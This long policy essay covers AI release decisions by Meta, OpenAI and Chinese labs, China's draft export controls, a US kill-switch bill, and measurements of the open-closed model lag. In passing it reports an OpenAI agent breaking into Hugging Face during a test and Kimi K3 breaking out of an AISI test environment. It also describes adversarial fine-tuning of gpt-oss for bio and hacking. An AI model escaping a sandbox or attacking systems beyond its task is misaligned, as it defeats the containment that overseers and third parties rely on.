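These are all promises to talk, to warn or to keep a person in the chain of command, and none limits what a company in either country may train or release. Most of what is public about them comes from state media or from Bessent, who has an interest in presenting them as a success. But the promises show that the two governments can treat AI as a shared danger while competing over it. The incident channel will also provide evidence, because after the next serious accident each side will know whether the other used it.

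### After the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

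The bill would probably not have covered the breach. A reportable incident has to happen outside structured testing and involve a system that its developer offers to others, but the agent started inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast's summary of the thresholds, the bill also would not have covered Fable 5 in June, because a company must have earned at least 500 million dollars from the system in the previous year, and Fable 5 was three days old. The sponsors were plainly willing to act, but their bill addressed a kind of accident that had not happened yet.

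Legislators changed what they proposed within days of the Hugging Face breach. Its effect on the president is harder to find. He was calling the danger a hoax two months later, and softened only in November, after his party's defeat. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't put America in "a deep second position" behind China, and that he was open to working with Democrats on them. The timing suggests that the election influenced him more than the breach did, although some voters may have had the breach in mind.

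Even the change in November may be smaller than it looks. On 13 September, a day before CBS News reported Trump's dismissal of regulation, Duster (2026) wrote in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that he was not against some guardrails.

### How far anyone can predict it

Predictions about Congress have been more accurate than predictions about the White House. Leicht and Phillips-Robins wrote in July that a major AI bill was unlikely to pass in 2026, and by the end of November none of the main federal proposals had become law. But a forecast of no licences, based on the executive order of 2 June, would have been wrong within ten days. Congress can act only if hundreds of people agree, and in most months they don't, so predictions of inaction are usually right. A cabinet secretary can act by signing a letter, and people outside the department may not know about it until it arrives.

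The odds in Congress have changed, though. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats will need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which means up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's opinion will therefore still matter a great deal, as will the opinions of senators such as Ted Cruz of Texas, who told reporters that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* also quotes him as opposing a new committee for that purpose.

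Democrats may also hinder their own efforts. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee heads have lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus with leaders from both parties, and Lieu wants his bill passed before the outgoing Congress ends.

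## Checking whether a release was chosen: Meta and OpenAI

The hypothetical former official who said "we had this locked up until the companies put it on the internet for free" was blaming developers rather than governments. Checking whether he is right requires looking at particular releases and asking whether the company could have done otherwise.

### Four questions to ask about a release

A release was a choice if the developer had a workable alternative, such as hosting the model, giving a few researchers access, publishing a weaker version or waiting. It also matters whether the developer knew what would follow, because a company whose weights have already leaked can't claim to be surprised the next time. The company's stated reasons are useful evidence, but they are partly advertising and should be compared with its interests. If firms with similar money and staff kept their weights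 private and prospered, keeping them private was possible.

The answers show who was responsible for a decision but not how much it affected diffusion, since a company may choose to publish a model when others are about to publish one just as good.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. The licence for approved researchers ruled out commercial use, and Meta said it was limiting access "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". A week later the models leaked, starting with a link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them.

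Meta didn't intend to publish LLaMA, but it chose to send the complete files to many outsiders who had only promised not to share them. It could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers query the model, as OpenAI was doing with GPT-3 at the time. Because Meta took an avoidable risk, the leak is self-inflicted, though in a weaker sense than a deliberate release. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking how the company had assessed that risk.

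### Llama 2 and Llama 3.1

Six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 and let anyone who accepted its licence download the weights, including for commercial use. By then it knew from experience that it couldn't recover weights once others had them. It also showed that it could hold back a finished model by delaying the version with 34 billion weights, which it said it hadn't had time to test thoroughly for harmful behaviour.

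Meta continued to use restricted releases for other models. *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (Meta, 2024) reports that in June 2024 the company released only "key components" of Chameleon, a model that handles both text and images, under a research-only licence. Restricted release was therefore still an option for Meta, even if such licences are hard to enforce.

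The following month Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the day. In an accompanying essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg argued that developers want models they can adapt and that no supplier can take away, and that open models are safer because more people examine them. His business reasons were that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps, and that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

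One of his arguments was itself a claim that control cannot work. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage and that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", so keeping models closed would mostly hurt small companies and universities. He treated theft by one government as no better than publication, and he assumed that technology companies' security would stay poor, although Meta could have spent more on its own.

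*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) points out that Meta kept a good deal of control over what it called open source. The licence for Llama 3.2, a later version, prohibited certain uses and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. Meta also kept its training data private, so outsiders could adjust a Llama model but couldn't rebuild it, and only Meta could make a true successor. Meta was therefore deciding what to give away and to whom.

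OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were meanwhile keeping their leading models closed. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 therefore meet every part of the test.

### What Meta had to gain

Economists call products that people use together, such as cars and petrol, complements. If petrol gets cheaper, people want more cars, so a carmaker would benefit if petrol were free. Truth on the Market describes in general terms the strategy of making a complement free, using the example of Linux, a free operating system. Companies built Android and much of cloud computing on Linux and made their money from the layers around it.

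Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. If capable AI is cheap, people can make more posts, videos and shop assistants for those services, and Meta doesn't have to pay a rival for it. Free models also lower what OpenAI and Google can charge. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta had arrived late and wanted to open up the field with a free model. PPC Land noted that Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay of August 2026 never mentions advertising.

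None of this proves that he was insincere, since a person can believe in open models and profit from them. But it does make the releases look more like choices, because a company that expects to gain from publishing isn't being forced to. If the motive was commercial, Meta should release its best models less freely once it starts to sell access to its models, because a model is then no longer just a complement.

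### Meta closes its models and reopens some

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that AI cleverer than people would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

Meta had concerns besides safety that summer. Llama 4 had come out in April, and critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the tests used to score it. *Life After Llama* recounts that Meta paid 14.3 billion dollars in June for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, made its co-founder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer, and offered some recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions. Spending on that scale gave Meta a financial reason to stop giving its models away.

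The new team's first product, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026, and Meta did not release the weights. Users could access it through Meta's app and website, but only selected customers could build on it, so Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), doesn't explain why the company withheld the weights.

Meta could have given a safety reason for hosting Muse Spark rather than releasing it for download. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* assessed the model's chemical and biological abilities as likely to be "high risk" before safeguards. Some of the safeguards were filters on Meta's own servers, which a downloaded copy would lack. This was a good reason to host the model, but there is no way to tell whether it persuaded Meta.

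Meta began publishing weights again on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion weights and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* reports that Meta tested the model before release and rated its chemical, biological, hacking and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower.

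The essay Zuckerberg published that day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, rests on a balance of power. He writes that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win in court even when in the wrong, but that justice would be fairer if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, where he thinks widely shared AI would help people find and fix the flaws in every system. He concludes that the danger is a few companies or governments holding the technology.

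The lawyer example works because both sides in a lawsuit get the same help at the same time. His argument is harder to make for biology, and he admits that there are few precedents to show how large the risk is. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta can adjust its next release or a hosted model, but not the weights it has already published.

He said Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which suggests that the gap was at least partly due to the reorganisation. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, thinks Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum after weaker models and to reassure investors.

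### OpenAI's route in the other direction

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published only a small version at first, saying it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over the next nine months it published larger versions one at a time while outside researchers looked for misuse. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, after reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Many researchers thought the worry was overdone, but the staged release worked as a method because OpenAI could still decide at each step not to release the next version.

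OpenAI then stopped publishing the weights of its language models for more than five years. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* links this to Microsoft's investment of a billion dollars. The investment did not end releases immediately, since OpenAI published the full GPT-2 four months after Microsoft announced it in July 2019. When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it said that the income would pay for research, that few others could afford to run so large a model, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if the model ran on its own servers. It still published some other models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper in 2022.

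OpenAI's leaders have criticized the company both for sharing too much and for sharing too little. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. At the time, Chinese and European open models were gaining users, and China's DeepSeek had just released one that alarmed American investors.

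In the spring of 2025 OpenAI promised an open-weight language model within months. Altman postponed it in June and again in July, when he said the company needed time for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights.

Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained a malicious version of the larger gpt-oss model. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The altered model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for "high" risk in both fields. It was slightly better than other open-weight models at some of the biology tasks but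 wasn't far ahead of them.

OpenAI ran this test itself, and outside experts only reviewed the method. Later techniques may also get more capability out of the same weights. The comparison with other open models is another worry. If each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those people can already download, a series of small steps could make very dangerous models public without anyone deciding that they should be.

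### Keeping one model and publishing another

Meta moved from open to closed and partly back, while OpenAI moved from staged release to closed and then published gpt-oss. In the summer of 2025 they were moving in opposite directions, with Zuckerberg warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced six days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. OpenAI grew between 2020 and 2025 while its main models were closed, and Meta built a following of developers by releasing Llama's weights, so the market did not force every developer into the same choice.

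OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, then two days later released GPT-5, its best model, and kept its weights private. Changed circumstances do not easily explain two decisions that a company took in the same week. They could more easily explain decisions taken further apart. DeepSeek's success might have pushed OpenAI into opening a model, and the cost of its new team might have pushed Meta into closing one.

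Meta did something similar in October 2026. On the 12th it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls its most capable models, and kept the weights of both private. Customers pay for Wonder by the amount of text. According to Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*, only subscribers to Meta's coding tool can use Wonder Full, reportedly on plans costing 50 or 200 dollars a month. On the 15th Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-weight model that Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises as able to run on Apple desktop computers.

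Meta made opposite decisions about two models even though its competitors, shareholders and managers were the same on both days. The difference also fits the commercial reading, because Meta charges for the better model and gives away the weaker one. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than 20 million dollars in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the free model. This condition lets small developers build on the model freely but stops a large cloud company from using it to undercut Meta.

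Meta also knew that people can modify open weights and run them on their own. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for that reason, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). Tests of other models suggest that a determined attacker can undo such training.

### How much freedom the companies had

Defenders of the companies can reply that the decisions were less free than all this suggests. A developer that falls behind loses customers, then staff, then funding. In 2023 OpenAI was far ahead of Meta, and giving away a model may have been the quickest way for Meta to matter. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2024 that open releases helped Meta recruit because people want to work on systems that will be widely used. In an August 2026 essay, he called AI probably the most competitive industry in history, with rivals copying innovations within months.

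The reply is strongest on competition. A company that withholds its weights may lose developers to one that doesn't, so each company has a reason to publish. A rule binding all of them would remove that reason. Withholding weights is therefore risky for a single company but still possible, just as a senator who may lose her seat can still vote for a bill. Meta had the money to host its models in 2023, and launched a hosted assistant that September.

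Recruitment explains less, since Meta hired some of the industry's highest-paid researchers while it was turning away from open weights, and OpenAI attracted staff throughout its closed years. Investors don't obviously want openness either. Meta's shares rose about 4 per cent on the day it launched the closed Muse Wonder, according to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*, although one day's trading is weak evidence. Meta's shareholders also can't easily overrule Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes. OpenAI has depended much more on outside money, so the argument about investors fits it better.

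Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that "the CEOs of all frontier labs currently have extensive authority over model releases". He said nobody, including him, should decide alone, and that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. Meta says Muse Spark Open passed its criteria. The directors' power will face a harder test when they have to refuse a model that Zuckerberg wants to publish.

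## Checking whether a release was chosen: Chinese developers

Meta and OpenAI could have kept their weights private, and each did so when it suited them. People often treat Chinese open-weight models, by contrast, as something Western governments have to live with. A common argument is that America gains nothing by holding back, because China will release a comparable model anyway. Whether that is right depends on whether the developers or the government in Beijing decide what to release, and on whether a chip shortage leaves the developers little choice.

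Most of the argument concerns four companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Alibaba, the online shopping and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, makes GLM.

### Whether Beijing ordered it

Chinese officials support open models. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for spreading AI through the economy that promised support for open-source communities and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach with Huawei's sales of telecoms equipment. Chinese state credit made the equipment affordable to poorer countries, which later found it hard to replace. She argues that Chinese companies now give weights away and charge for the cloud services around them, and that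 foreign users come to depend on the next release more than on the model they already have.

Beijing has encouraged open releases without requiring them, and other Chinese companies have ignored the encouragement. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has kept the main models behind Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, on its own servers. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, argued in 2024 that closed models were better for business, and Baidu began publishing its main models only in mid-2025, after DeepSeek's success. Beijing doesn't appear to have punished either company. A Chinese developer with enough money could therefore keep its weights private. State strategy helps explain why Beijing welcomed open releases, but it is a weaker explanation of why any particular company made them.

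### What the companies gained

The best-supported motive is the need to win trust and users abroad. ChinaTalk (2026) describes Chinese developers as fast followers that gained trust by publishing their weights and won users worldwide at the cost of revenue. A bank in Jakarta may not want to send its customers' data to a server in Beijing, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines. Sharma quotes a Malaysian description of Chinese open models as "something you can control".

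After Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, one of its engineers gave a similar reason on his blog. He wrote that the company had published the model first of all to gain a reputation, and that a hosted service would have attracted much less attention. He also valued the help of outside programmers, who had adapted the model to other hardware within a day.

The evidence on recruitment comes mainly from Liang. In 2024 he told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage, that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. He called openness more cultural than commercial. A founder has good reason to say this to people he hopes to hire, but DeepSeek's conduct is consistent with what he said. The company has published nearly all its main models, and because it had the hedge fund's money, it didn't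 need to sell access to them.

Scarce computing power is also a plausible motive for publishing a model, though nobody has shown how much it matters. A company that publishes a model can let other hosts serve many of its users. When Moonshot ran short of chips in July 2026 and turned customers away, they could still use Kimi K3 elsewhere. If this motive matters, American chip controls have given Chinese developers a reason to publish.

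One way to check is to compare companies with different amounts of hardware. Alibaba and ByteDance have more chips than most Chinese developers and have kept many of their best models closed, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have usually published theirs. A shortage of chips would explain this difference, but so would smaller companies' greater need to build a reputation, and the comparison can't separate the two.

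There is less evidence for the claim that Chinese companies publish their models in order to undercut American prices. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that models such as Kimi K3 offer better pricing than American rivals, but low prices may be a result of openness rather than its purpose. When DeepSeek's cheap V2 model set off a price war in 2024, the first companies to suffer were its Chinese competitors, and Liang told 36Kr that he hadn't meant to start one. Alibaba has a clearer commercial reason, because its free models, like Meta's, help sell something else. Sharma describes Qwen as a funnel into Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in new infrastructure.

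### Models they kept, and Kimi K3

Three of the four companies have also withheld models. Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only as hosted services in 2025 while publishing weaker Qwen models. Moonshot described its K1.5 model in a paper in January 2025 but did not release the weights. In 2024 Z.ai, then called Zhipu, hosted its flagship GLM-4 and published only a much smaller version. All three could therefore keep a model private. Moonshot and Z.ai moved towards openness under competitive pressure after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in January 2025, but they had other ways to respond.

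Kimi K3 is the most important release in the current dispute. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, so it had eleven days to change its mind. It also could have kept earning from its hosted service, and according to Sharma its income from that service has reportedly tripled since the release. The model's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot was choosing its terms much as Meta had with Llama, so the release was self-inflicted by the same test, even if a shortage of chips made releasing the weights more attractive.

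Moonshot also had plenty of warning about what happens to published weights, since LLaMA had leaked more than three years earlier. Concern about misuse was spreading among Chinese developers at the time, and Z.ai treated publication as a decision that needed preparation. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in August Z.ai reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and told organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights.

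### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48. They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The additions are still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the same technologies since that day.

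MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires a company, before exporting a listed technology, to record in the ministry's online system who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. The requirement covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and passing control of its Chinese owner to a foreigner, including exports that were under way on 16 October. ChinaTalk connects the rule on ownership with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed.

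Registration lets officials see what companies are exporting and guard against possible risks, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. It is not a request for permission, and the firm says companies shouldn't mistake it for a ban or ignore it. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim register like this.

Licences would come later, when the ministries adopt the new catalogue. The draft would cover a large model's weights as well as the unpublished know-how behind it, such as source code, architecture, intermediate copies saved during training, and techniques for training the model or running it faster. It applies to any model that meets one of three tests:

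- the developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which is another word for weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export, on any of several measures.

The computing threshold is the same as in the 2023 American executive order and California's law, but no Chinese training run has reached it yet. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit.

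The threshold on parameters matters more because of how Chinese laboratories economise. Many of their models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each token of text. The computing needed for training is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of weights active for each token and T is the number of tokens. One Alibaba model has the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which by Alibaba's usual convention means 2.4 trillion weights with 95 billion active at a time. If Alibaba trained such a model on 35 trillion tokens, it would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the limit. A model of the same size with every weight active would need about 5 × 10²⁶, well above it. Counting parameters catches both. A developer could avoid this test by stopping just short of two trillion, but might then meet the one on rankings.

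ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan have models near or above one trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed two trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. It draws on public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large platforms, with measures that include specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. These rankings often differ. A fairly weak model could need a licence because it is popular, and a developer might not know in advance whether its model would meet the test.

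### What the draft leaves out

Whether a model that meets a test needs a licence also depends on how it reaches a foreign user. The account below draws on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, and IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which reprints the ministry's answers to reporters.

| How the model reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the proposal |
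|---|---|
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes new weights | Licence, which the ministry says it will grant automatically |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The developer installs it on someone else's servers abroad | Licence |
| The user sends requests through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
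| A lightweight version runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |

Kimi K3's published weights are therefore beyond the proposal's reach, but Moonshot would still need a licence to export the unpublished code behind them.

The automatic licence could make it quicker to release a model's weights to everybody than to give them to one company, the reverse of what a rule meant to keep dangerous models from spreading would do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes the ordinary procedure for restricted technology. A company applies before serious negotiations and waits up to 30 working days for a letter, then signs a contract and waits up to 15 more for the permit. A company that wanted to give its weights privately to one American cloud provider might therefore wait up to nine weeks,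 while a company that gave them to everybody could go ahead almost at once.

The automatic licence is available only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code, changes it to escape detection, and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the category of Chinese data that the state guards most closely. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the promised exemptions and automatic licences as law until the ministries publish the final catalogue.

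### From October to early December

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed both an open release and overseas licensing. The report suggests that officials expect companies to register before they publish weights. It also suggests that registration didn't delay either company for long, though the broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system ran smoothly.

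In November several developers released models with weaker hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson attribute the changes to the proposed export ban, and the timing is consistent with that.

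But some of this might have happened anyway. Alibaba was already withholding flagship models in 2025, and Z.ai's security review took place two months before the announcement. Developers could also see the danger. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also broken out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models would soon be able to do real harm in hacking and then in biology. The reduced models are good evidence that Chinese companies can hold something back before release, whatever their main reason for doing so.

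Consultation on the proposal closed on 15 November. Five days later Akin wrote that the list of controlled technologies and the activities that companies must register were still unsettled, and in early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the proposal as a consultation draft. MOFCOM moved faster on robots. On 30 November it explained new rules that will require licences to export certain robots, their parts and software from 29 December, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026). Those rules don't cover chatbots or their weights, but they show that the ministry is willing to put controls into force in an industry where China leads.

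### Closing the door, or showing that it can

One reading is that Beijing has begun to close its open models. The limits are low enough to catch most next-generation models, and the ranking test gives officials wide discretion. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, quotes Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who was concerned that compliance could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and global cloud providers. Colville also said it was unclear what the promised immediate clearance would mean in practice. Alibaba's closed flagship model also fits this reading.

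Thorbecke takes the other view, that Beijing is making clear it could stop the flow, though it isn't doing so now. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* gives the official position that China wants to prevent misuse while encouraging open-source development, and that companies may export open-source AI once they register the exports. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01 is more direct about power, arguing that American chip restrictions long put China on the defensive and that China now has advantages of its own to protect and bargain with.

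Events so far fit Thorbecke's view better. Two prominent developers completed open releases within a week of the announcement, and the draft gives open releases easier terms than private deals. Beijing has also used the catalogue this way before. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. The change did not affect TikTok's users, but ByteDance then needed Chinese permission to sell the app with its algorithm. MOFCOM reminded Washington of this in 2023, when American officials pressed for a sale.

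The two readings differ less than they seem, because a register and a licensing office that approve everything this year can refuse something next year without a new law. The ministry already says it will give extra help to members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, so it may later treat countries differently. But if Beijing mainly wants leverage, it has a reason to keep allowing releases, since a threat to withhold the next model works only on people who use the current one.

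### "China will release it anyway"

Suppose an American executive tells a Senate hearing, "If we keep our weights private, a Chinese lab will publish the same thing within months, so all we lose is the market." He is right about anything Kimi K3 can already do, because nobody can take it back. But his claim about a more dangerous model that doesn't yet exist is a prediction of what a few companies and one ministry will decide, and their decisions have varied. Alibaba has withheld flagship models, and Tencent and Moonshot have cut back their models' hacking abilities.

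His prediction also assumes that Chinese releases don't depend on what Americans do. Chinese developers train partly on rented American chips and, according to American estimates, gain months by distilling American models. An American company that limits bulk access to its best model may therefore also delay comparable Chinese models.

The executive can still reasonably reply that if American companies keep their weights private, Chinese developers have more to gain from publishing theirs, because buyers who want a model they can control have fewer alternatives. Z.ai, for example, advertised a model as "free of borders" the day after the American government shut down Fable 5. The proposed controls also don't aim to keep dangerous capabilities scarce in general. A model that can help someone make a virus could get an automatic licence if it falls under none of the prohibited categories.

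Announcement 48 weakens his argument in another way. The final catalogue would give Beijing a legal way to stop its companies from publishing, and so to keep any promise it might make in its talks with Washington. People who say Western restraint is pointless often assume that Beijing cannot or will not stop these companies. The power helps only if Beijing wants to use it, and so far it has not publicly refused any developer.

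Western governments should therefore plan for more Chinese open-weight models in 2027, but they have no good reason to assume that China will publish everything its developers can build. The wording of the final catalogue on automatic licences will be some evidence of what Beijing intends. Better evidence will come from how Beijing responds when Alibaba or Moonshot applies to publish a model much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

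## Estimating how much spread a release decision caused

Moonshot, Meta and OpenAI all published weights that they could have kept private. To estimate how much such a decision spread a capability, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private. If another company would have published an equally good model a month later, the release made the capability public a month early, but if nobody else would have done so, it may have made it public years early.

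### Four dates

The estimate needs four dates, all for the same fixed capability:

1. the day a closed model first had it;
2. the day an open-weight model first matched it;
3. the day an open-weight model from a different developer matched it;
4. the day somebody without any open-weight model could have afforded to train their own.

The time from the first date to the second is the lag between open and closed models, the figure people usually quote. It measures how long defenders had to prepare. By keeping its weights private, the first open developer could have delayed the spread from the second date to the third. If every developer had done so, the delay would have lasted until the fourth.

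The claim that "open models are only four months behind" describes how soon the public gets what the leading companies have while several developers are publishing freely. It doesn't show what would happen if one or all of those developers stopped, though people often use it to judge the effect of withholding a model.

### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had scored no higher. The average lag was four months, compared with about three in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

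Under the "no better" standard, an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of recalculations of the scores, each using a random sample of the test results. That standard is generous, and the lag grew to six months when the researchers required the open model's main score to be strictly higher.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only hacking. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. They also tested models on simulated company networks, including one that takes 32 steps to compromise and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older on the short tasks, and as well as one nearly seven months older on the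 networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

AISI warns that these results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. It also doesn't claim that open models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

### Where the scores mislead

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and how far it lags behind closed models depends heavily on the test. CAISI, the American testing body, compared them on general ability and hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

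| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, from AISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, from CAISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, from CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks, from AISI | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | nearly 7 months |

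A general score can also hide a weakness in the ability that worries people. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on a general index when Moonshot published its weights. But when British and American government testers had it try to exploit 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, it did far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

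An open model's lag behind closed models on its release day can be much shorter than the wait for an open model with a particular ability. Raschka puts the largest Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind in July 2024, because no closed model had reached its score before May. But according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the same model was the first open one to match GPT-4's abilities, more than a year after GPT-4 came out. Both figures can be right, since Llama 3.1 surpassed GPT-4 and nearly caught up with its successors. The longer figure is the relevant one for estimating when criminals could first download a model as capable as GPT-4.

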